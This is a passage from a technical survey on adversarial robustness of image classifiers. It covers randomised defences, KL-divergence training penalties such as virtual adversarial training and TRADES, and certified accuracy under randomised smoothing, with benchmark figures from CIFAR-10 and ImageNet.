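The same construction works with ten photographs and ten labels in a space of nine or more dimensions. The best deterministic classifier then has a risk of 0.9, while the randomised one still has a risk of 0.5. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study this gap for data distributions with finitely many points and no restriction on the classifiers, and construct distributions for which it approaches ½.

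Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that a gap requires particular patterns of conflict. Two images conflict if they have different labels and some image lies within the attack budget of both. The three photographs form one such pattern, because every pair conflicts but no image is within the budget of all three. These patterns don't guarantee a gap, and the researchers expect that no quick test for one exists. If the budget allows only invisible changes, an image within the budget of two conflicting photographs would have to look like both, which should be rare for clear photographs. The practical gain from this effect may therefore be small.

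### Recent defences

Designers still use randomness, often against attackers who can only submit images and read the network's scores. These attackers can also average repeated answers. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) found that an averaging attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one noise-based defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence multiplies the network's raw outputs by a random factor, which lowered the success rate by at least about 45%. But because a positive factor never changes which label scores highest, any adversarial example for the undefended network still works, and the defence only makes it harder to find.

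*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tested random scaling against two attacks, one that uses averaging and one that tries to learn a defence's pattern. The paper's own defence was more robust than random scaling under the more successful of the two. The paper's explanation is that averaging removes variance but not a fixed bias, so a consistent distortion can mislead the attacker more reliably than a random one.

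*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that evaluators easily overestimate the robustness of random defences, and tests its own white-box defence for this. Accuracy fell steadily as a gradient attack took more steps, which suggests that the gradients were useful to the attacker. The defence also kept 81.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, compared with 86.8% on clean images. The Square Attack result is weaker evidence because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, randomness itself interferes with black-box attacks.

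*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* notes that attackers have often beaten uncertified random defences by averaging over the noise. It therefore adds a certificate based on the network's average raw outputs. If no output can change by more than twice the length of the attack's perturbation, the gap between the top two outputs shrinks by at most four times that length, so the certified radius is a quarter of the gap. Because this protection comes from the limit on the outputs, it would hold against repeated attempts. But the radius is valid only if the limit holds for the whole network, and the paper derives the factor of two for a single block of layers. Two such blocks in a row could in general multiply a change by four.

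The best remaining argument for mixtures of networks is that they need less computation than deterministic ensembles, because a mixture runs only one network for each answer while an ensemble runs all of them. In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag trained mixtures with a method called BARRE, which takes account of how the networks fail together, and reported robustness similar to that of a deterministic ensemble for a fraction of the computation. They also found that a single larger network with adversarial training could match the ensemble's robustness using the same amount of computation as the ensemble, so mixtures need to be compared with that option as well.

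## Does penalising KL divergence in training make a classifier robust?

KL divergence can also be used to train a classifier whose answers are not random. The developer adds a training penalty that uses KL divergence to measure how much a small change to an image changes the network's softmax scores. Networks trained this way withstand known attacks far better than normally trained networks, but a low penalty does not prove that every small change to an image will leave the network's answer the same.

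Let s(x) be the list of scores the network gives image x. Softmax scores are not answer frequencies, so the KL divergence between s(x) and s(x + δ) does not measure a change in how often the network gives each answer. In principle, it could still be used to prove that an image's label cannot change. By the earlier formula for the nearest tie, a photograph with scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) keeps its label while KL(s(x)‖s(x + δ)) stays below 0.147. But the proof requires knowing the largest divergence that any change within the budget can cause. Training uses only a short search, which may find a divergence well below that maximum, and it searches only around the training images.

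### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed a penalty of this kind to reduce ordinary test errors, especially when few images have labels. The loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\alpha}\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative logarithm of the score for the true label. The weight λ sets the importance of steady scores relative to correct ones. The clean scores come first in the divergence and serve as fixed targets, so each update moves the scores at x + δ towards those at x. The penalty does not use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

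Finding the worst δ takes some care, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero too. Close to x, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is therefore the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, approximate it as follows:

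1. Pick a random direction and move a distance of 10⁻⁶ along it.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at that point. Multiplying by H stretches the random direction most along the worst one, so the gradient leans towards it.
3. Rescale the gradient to length α, add it to the image, and update the network to reduce the loss there.

Repeating the first two steps would improve the approximation, but one round was enough in the experiments. Training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

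On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled pictures, the test error was 14.9%, compared with 18.6% when δ had the same length but a random direction. With all 50,000 labels, the penalty reduced the error from 6.7% to 5.8%, and random directions reduced it to 6.3%. Miyato and colleagues explain that random directions penalise the sum of H's eigenvalues, while their method concentrates on the largest. These error rates were measured on unaltered pictures, so they do not show how well the networks would resist a strong attack.

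### TRADES and the boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a similar penalty as a defence and called it TRADES. They start by splitting the adversarial risk of a deterministic classifier into two parts:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}=R+R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The boundary error R_bdy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the attacker's budget of a decision boundary. The equation is true by definition, since an attacker succeeds either on an image the classifier already mislabels or on one it would mislabel after a small change.

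The two parts can conflict. In one example, the inputs are points on a line divided into strips as wide as the attacker's budget, labelled alternately "cat" and "dog". A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no ordinary errors, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its adversarial risk is 1. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a risk of ½ with or without an attack.

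Neither part has a useful gradient, because both count errors. For two labels, Zhang and colleagues therefore bound them with smooth quantities. Let the sign of f(x) give the label, let y be +1 or −1, and let φ be a decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. If an attack can change the label, then f(x)f(x + δ) is zero or negative and φ of it is at least 1. The average of φ at the worst δ is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Their theorem is

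$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}-R^*\le\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha}\varphi\big(\lambda f(x)f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here R_φ is the average of φ(f(x)y), a star marks the lowest value that any classifier could reach, and ψ is a function that depends on φ. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight that appears here as λ.)

Zhang and colleagues introduce KL divergence when they extend the method to many labels, a step they describe as heuristic, so it is not part of the theorem. The theorem also assumes the exact worst δ and an average over the true data distribution, but training provides neither, and the training loss drops ψ. The theorem therefore motivates TRADES but does not bound the error of a network trained with it.

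The penalty also covers more than the boundary error. It applies to images that the network already gets wrong, where it trains the network to repeat the wrong answer, and to changes that do not reach the boundary. In a test of the theorem on handwritten 1s and 3s, the bound was roughly twice as large as the error, which was only about 0.006. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the difference between the two sides, less than 0.007, as evidence that the bound is tight.

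The TRADES loss for many labels is

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\alpha}\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues write the second term as the cross-entropy between the two lists of scores, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of s(x), and note that the two lists can be swapped. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, put the clean scores first, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked scores first. The order matters when the scores change a lot. If an attack changes them from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), the KL divergence is 0.46 with the clean scores first and 1.18 with the attacked scores first, so the second order gives a larger penalty when an attack makes a confident network unsure.

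For CIFAR-10, TRADES first adds a little noise to each picture, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the original picture. It then takes ten steps to increase the divergence, changing every pixel value by 0.007 at each step and keeping the result within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 from the original. Finally, it updates the network to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Unlike virtual adversarial training, TRADES also lets this update change the network's scores for the original picture.

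A larger weight λ makes the classifier more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under projected gradient descent from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising λ to 5 increased accuracy under attack to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.7%.

The next table gives results for larger CIFAR-10 networks under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.031. The 2018 method of Madry and colleagues is standard adversarial training, which has no KL term.

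| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes under random noise (2016) | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

At λ = 1, TRADES beat the older method by one or two points on both measures. Its much larger gain at λ = 6 came partly from giving up clean accuracy. The search for the worst δ matters a lot, since penalising changes under random noise instead left the network with almost no robustness (first row).

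Stronger attacks later reduced these figures. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, as 44.0% for Madry and colleagues, 53.1% for TRADES and 53.4% for Rice and colleagues, who used adversarial training without the KL penalty but stopped before the network overfitted. Their network was twice as wide as the one in the TRADES paper, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the advantage of TRADES can be achieved without the KL penalty.

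### Consistency under noise

Random noise is enough if the developer is going to smooth the network afterwards. A larger p₁ gives a larger certified radius, so it helps if the network gives the same answer on all the noisy copies of an image. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train for this directly. For each training image, the program makes two noisy copies, computes the scores for both and takes the average, s̄. It then reduces the cross-entropy of each copy with the true label, plus λ times

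$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar s\,\|\,s(x+\varepsilon)\big)+H(\bar s)$$

where ε is the noise and H is the entropy.

The average, s̄, is the first argument of the divergence. If the two copies have scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), then s̄ is (0.7, 0.3), and the divergences are 0.154 and 0.082. The divergences are zero when the copies have the same scores, whether both have (0.5, 0.5) or both have (0.9, 0.1). The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the entropy term pushes the network towards answers that are definite as well as consistent.

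Cohen and colleagues' certificate is valid for any base classifier, so a badly chosen penalty can shrink the certified radii without invalidating them.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the penalty with λ = 10 raised the average certified radius from 0.525 to 0.725, counting misclassified pictures as zero. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 65.7% to 64.8%. Raising λ to 20 increased the radius slightly, to 0.737, but reduced accuracy to 59.0%. The main competing method, SmoothAdv, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. With its best settings, it reached a radius of 0.717 and took 23 hours to train, compared with 9 hours for the penalty method. On ImageNet with σ = 1, SmoothAdv had a slightly larger radius, 1.040 compared with 1.008.

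If the weight λ on the KL penalty is too large, the classifier loses accuracy. On MNIST with λ = 40, the smoothed classifier often had the largest possible radius for every digit, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lists consistency training among several ways to train the base classifier, and reports that the best results at small radii come from methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model.

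### Does the penalty have to be KL?

For small changes, the choice of distance hardly matters. Suppose that an attack changes the network's raw output for label j by a_j. When these changes are small,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}s_j s_k\,(a_j-a_k)^2$$

which is a weighted squared error. Reversing the divergence gives the same result, and so does doubling the squared Hellinger distance. Any advantage of KL must therefore come from larger changes, or from how its gradient acts on the network.

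On MNIST at σ = 1, Jeong and Shin tried squared error and plain KL divergence in place of KL divergence with an entropy term. Both increased certified robustness, so KL was not essential, but neither matched the version with the entropy term at any of the weights they tried. With large weights, both often pushed the scores close to uniform.

The choice of scores to compare made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues' stability training also uses cross-entropy, but it compares the scores on noisy images with the scores on the clean image instead of with the average over noise. In Jeong and Shin's tests on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it gave an average radius of 0.521, no better than training with noise alone. Jeong and Shin argue that stability training is too demanding because the network has to do well on clean images as well as noisy ones, although the smoothed classifier only uses noisy ones.

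The most detailed study of the KL term in adversarial training starts from its gradient. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) first split the loss into two parts, and Cui and colleagues develop the idea. Let o and s be the raw outputs and scores for the clean image, and o′ and s′ those for the attacked one. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial o'_j}=s'_j-s_j\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial o_j}=\sum_k s_j s_k\big[(o_j-o_k)-(o'_j-o'_k)\big]$$

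The first gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy with the clean scores as the target. The second is the gradient of a squared error that compares the gap between each pair of labels before and after the attack and weights the pair by s_j s_k. Training with KL is therefore the same as training with both losses, where the cross-entropy acts on the attacked outputs and the squared error acts on the clean ones.

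Cui and colleagues see two faults in this. The squared error acts only on the clean outputs, so it has no effect when the training method holds them fixed, as virtual adversarial training does. The weights also depend on the scores for a single image. For two labels, the weight is 0.25 when the scores are equal but 0.0099 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, so the squared error has little effect when the network is confident. If the network is confidently wrong, pairs that include the wrong label get the largest weights.

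The generalised loss lets the squared error act on both sets of outputs. It also raises the weights to the power 0.4, which shrinks the ratio between the two weights in this example from 25 to less than 4. It computes the weights from the average scores for the image's true class. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The baseline is an improved version of TRADES.

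| Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| Squared error acts on both sets of outputs | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| The same, with flatter weights | 64.2% | 31.7% |
| The same, with flatter weights from class averages | 65.8% | 31.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the weights, and the asymmetry made little difference. The best loss in the table is no longer a KL divergence, which is evidence against KL having a special role. Some of the gain may come from having more settings to tune. For example, changing the weight on the cross-entropy part from 2 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 31.0% to 31.9%.

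Other comparisons give mixed results. *D2R* (2025) reports that adding KL divergence to squared error made networks more robust than squared error alone. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* that squared error did better than KL in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one. Distillation involves no attacker, so this result is only indirect evidence about robustness.

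### Current standings

More training data has improved robustness much more than replacing the KL loss with a better one. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a classifier trained with Cui and colleagues' loss on ordinary data reached 57.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 20 million generated images and a different network, accuracy reached 67.8%. The existing method for training on generated images, which uses the KL loss, had already reached 67.3% with the same network and amount of data.

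Cui and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. At least for CIFAR-10, this can only hold among similar networks trained on similar data. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry at this budget was a larger network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic pictures, with 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean pictures.

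## How accurate are certified classifiers?

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet test photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. By 2022 a method that removes most of the noise before classifying had raised this to 71%. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably cannot change within the radius.

### The 2019 baseline

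The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. They tried three noise levels and listed the best one for each radius, so the rows describe three different classifiers.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand labels would be right 0.1% of the time. The figures come from 500 photographs, so each could be off by about four percentage points.

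A radius of 0.5 allows changes half as large as those given earlier for an ℓ2 length of 1.0. An attacker can change one number by 127 steps out of 255, a thousand numbers by 4 steps each, or about 16,000 of the photograph's 150,528 numbers by one step each. All but the most concentrated of these changes would be hard to see.

### Attacking the vote during training

Cohen and colleagues had already proved the largest radius that p₁ and p₂ can justify, so most later gains came from base classifiers that give more consistent answers under noise. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained the base classifier with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it prepares the network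 for attacks on clean images, while smoothing gives it only noisy ones.

Let s_y be the base classifier's softmax score for the true label. SmoothAdv looks for the δ that maximises the first of these two quantities, while Cohen and colleagues had suggested the second and found it ineffective:

$$-\ln\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[s_y(x+\delta+\varepsilon)\big]\qquad\qquad \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[-\ln s_y(x+\delta+\varepsilon)\big]$$

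Suppose there are two labels and we test each attack on two noisy copies. Under one attack, the true label scores 0.99 on one copy and 0.01 on the other. Under a second attack, it scores 0.2 on both. The second attack is better because it lowers the average score to 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the first. The first formula correctly gives the second attack a higher value (1.61 against 0.69). The second formula gives the first attack a higher value (2.31 against 1.61), because the logarithm gives a single very low score so much weight.

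During training, SmoothAdv estimates the average using one to eight noise draws, moves the image in the direction that lowers this average, and trains the network on noisy copies of the result. This search is a heuristic, but that doesn't affect the validity of the final certificate.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0.

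### Removing the noise first

Ordinary image classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so smoothing usually requires training a special network. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate is still valid because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the denoisers of the time were not good enough, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

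Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model. These models generate images, but they learn to do so by recovering training images from noisy versions of the form

$$\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two kinds of noisy image differ only in scale. To match them, the program finds the step at which (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √a_t. For σ = 1 this means a_t = ½. (Here σ refers to pixel values from −1 to 1, so it corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale.)

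A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues ran it only once, to estimate the clean image. This took much less computation, and classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. Their explanation is that the noisy image already contains all the available information about the original. Each further step adds a little new noise, which can only destroy some of that information, and the model then fills in details that may belong to the wrong class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors build up over many steps.

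The next table compares certified accuracy, using the best of three noise levels for each entry. The ImageNet figures for SmoothAdv come from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
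| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 58% | 38% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |

Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii. On ImageNet, it beat the best earlier result by 14 percentage points at radius 0.5, but at radius 3.0 it was 10 points behind the best rival that Carlini and colleagues list, which certified 23.4%. This is probably because many different images could have produced the same very noisy one, so the denoiser's single estimate is blurred and unlike the classifier's training images. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images recovered some of the loss, raising certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 32.1% to 35.5%.

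Some of the advantage comes from extra data, since the method uses large models that other groups trained on more images than the benchmark provides. When SmoothAdv also used extra data on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.4%, compared with 65.5% for the fine-tuned diffusion method. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv was ahead, with 39.6%.

### Why one noise level does not suit every image

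Choosing the best noise level for each radius overstates how accurate all these methods would be in practice, because a deployed system has to use a single noise level. With 10,000 draws, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80, while much larger noise makes many images unrecognisable.

The best noise level also varies from image to image. Suppose a classifier's input is a single number, and the classifier answers "cat" whenever that number is within 1 of its original value. At σ = 0.1 every noisy copy is labelled "cat", but 100,000 draws can certify a radius of only 0.38. At σ = 0.5, 95% of copies are labelled "cat" and the radius is about 0.85. At σ = 1 the share of "cat" labels falls to 68% and the radius to 0.47, and at σ = 1.5 "cat" is no longer the majority label. If the "cat" region were twice as wide, the best noise level would be twice as large. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*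 (2020) describes the same rise and fall in radius for regions in many dimensions, and shows that the peak radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Picking the noise level that gives each image its largest radius can invalidate the certificate. The theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the system chooses a different σ for the attacked image, it is running a different smoothed classifier there, and the radius calculated at x does not guarantee that classifier's answer. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which such a method reports a radius of over 50 around a point, although another point inside that radius gets a different label.

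One repair is to store every certified image and give the same label to any later image within its certified radius. The system's answers then depend on which images it saw earlier, and it cannot process images in parallel.

### Dual Randomised Smoothing

Sun and colleagues proved in their paper on Dual Randomised Smoothing that σ may vary as long as it stays constant near the image being certified. If the chosen σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier with that σ has a certified radius of R_c, then the label cannot change within

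$$\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c)$$

Within this distance, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with one noise level, so the usual theorem applies regardless of how σ varies further away.

To guarantee that σ stays constant, they treat the choice of noise level as a classification problem and smooth that as well:

1. A first network looks at many copies of the image with noise of σ = 1 and votes for one of the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The ordinary certificate for this vote gives R_σ.
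2. A second network classifies fresh copies with the chosen noise level, and its certificate gives R_c.

If the first radius is 0.9 and the second is 1.2, the system certifies 0.9. Either certificate could be false, so each gets half of the permitted error rate η. With 100,000 draws, σ = 1 and an estimated share of 99%, this reduces the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the first network, the developer estimates the radius that each noise level gives on every training image. Choosing the wrong level matters more for some images than for others. If the radii at the three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the middle level gives a positive radius, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any level does almost as well. The developer therefore uses a softmax of the radii as the training targets, which gives the middle level a weight of 0.71 for the first image and 0.36 for the second. Consistency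 training then makes the network's choice of level more stable under noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 draws per picture. The first three rows use the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that always uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the picture.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
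|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, equal to 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, their relative gains at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points. At radius 2.0, the dual method was 8.2 points behind Multiscale (17.0% against 25.2%).

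On ImageNet, plain diffusion denoising with a single fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, while the dual method certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 also did better at every radius in the table up to 1.25. The dual method's advantage is that it certifies some images at radii where the smaller noise levels certify none. A perfect choice of noise level would match or beat every fixed level at every radius, so the shortfall must come from choosing the wrong level and from images where R_σ is smaller than R_c.

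The method takes about 60% longer per CIFAR-10 image than ordinary smoothing. Preparing the ImageNet training targets took far more computation, about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

### Other results from 2026

The strongest alternatives to smoothing are networks built so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For such a network, the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2, is a certified radius, so a gap of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. The certificate takes one run of the network instead of the thousands that smoothing needs, and it has no sampling error.

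*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the network had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certified 22.4% of photographs at radius 1.0, about 8 percentage points more than the previous best of this type. Its certified accuracy is still well below the 54.3% for diffusion denoising at the same radius, and below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019. On CIFAR-10, with generated training images, it certified 55.8% at radius 0.42, while fine-tuned diffusion denoising certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

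Two other papers report high figures that are hard to rely on. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* reports 55.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, but its certificate relies on the single-block limit discussed earlier. Its comparison lists Cohen and colleagues' method at 0% for σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, although Cohen and colleagues measured 49%. Lin and colleagues report 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best sampled method, but their radii are approximate and not true certificates.

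### Average radius or accuracy at a fixed radius?

Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using this measure. A classifier that gives every image the same label is right on only one class, but because its label never changes, its average radius grows without limit as the number of noise draws increases.

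The ranking of two classifiers can even depend on the number of draws. Suppose there are two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label, and the other gives every image its correct label on 90% of noisy copies. The second classifier has the larger average certified radius with 100 draws per image (0.756 against 0.750), but the smaller one with 200 draws (0.909 against 0.913).

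The average radius also increases when a classifier improves on images that were already easy. Raising p₁ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising p₁ from 0 to 0.76 on another image. Raising p₁ from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard image adds nothing.

To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues trained networks to exploit it. They dropped hard images partway through training, used images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that would make the networks misclassify easy images. The table compares the results with plain noise training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.

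| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

This gave the highest average radius of any method compared, although the network's accuracy at radius zero was nearly ten percentage points lower. The average reflects real gains at large radii, but it doesn't show which pictures the network gets wrong in exchange. A face-recognition system could have a high average radius and still never learn to recognise some people.

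Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed a new best result with a customised model, and seven of them based the claim on the average alone. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p₁ over the test images. The first option still combines results from several classifiers into one row, so a reader choosing a system to deploy also needs the full results for each noise level.

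### How much of the gap is real vulnerability?

A classifier's true accuracy under the worst attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack, except for a small chance of sampling error. When the two are far apart, the certified bound may be too loose or the attack too weak.

Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.25. It classified 81.3% of pictures correctly and certified 50.0% at radius 0.5, a gap of 31.3 points. A picture needs a p₁ of 97.7% to reach that radius. With 100,000 draws, sampling error raises the required p₁ only to about 97.9%, so it explains very little of the gap.

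The standard calculation further reduces the certified radius by treating all the other labels as one. If the leading label has 96% of the vote and the runner-up has 1%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51, but the standard one gives 0.44. Delattre and colleagues point out that the loss is greatest at high noise, where the votes are spread over many labels.

Attacks can help show which of the remaining pictures are really vulnerable. On other CIFAR-10 networks, Hayes found adversarial examples at 2 to 2.5 times the KL radius, which is at most about twice the exact radius. The network here certified 66.7% of pictures at radius 0.25, and another 14.6% were classified correctly but had a smaller radius. If Hayes's result held for every picture, that 14.6% would have adversarial examples within 0.5. Another 16.7% had radii between 0.25 and 0.5, and these may or may not be vulnerable at 0.5.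 This is a rough estimate, and a stronger attack might have found closer examples.

Comparing different networks makes the gap look larger. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) puts the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues certified at most 25%. This difference doesn't measure how loose the proof is, because the certificate also covers many changes outside the ℓ∞ budget and the two networks were trained differently.

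*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack on the same classifiers, using network traffic instead of images. Accuracy under attack was higher in every test, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the gap to using only 200 draws per certificate. This is plausible because, at σ = 0.25, an input with 80% of the vote has an exact radius of 0.21, but 200 draws would usually fail to certify even 0.15. The attacks were also weak because the attacker designed them against a different model, and the paper measured their success only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

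If accuracy under attack falls clearly below certified accuracy, the certificate must be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe such an error in a program for certifying networks that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. For one model, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that distance.

Smoothing can fail in a similar way if the system discards some of the noisy copies, such as those the network is unsure about. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that keeps one copy in ten and gives 90% of those the same label. With two labels, putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But an attack can also change which copies the system keeps, so the formula needs the probability that a copy is both kept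 and given that label, which is 0.09. With 0.01 for the other label, the valid radius is 0.49σ. They tested a published filter of this type and found images whose label changed inside the incorrectly calculated radius.

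## Which attacks and outputs do the certificates leave out?

A smoothing certificate covers small ℓ2 changes to the input of a classifier that picks one label from a short list. It gives little protection against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, and none against one that rotates a photograph or covers part of it with a sticker. Systems that output a number, a path or a paragraph need a different certificate or a way to turn their output into a label.

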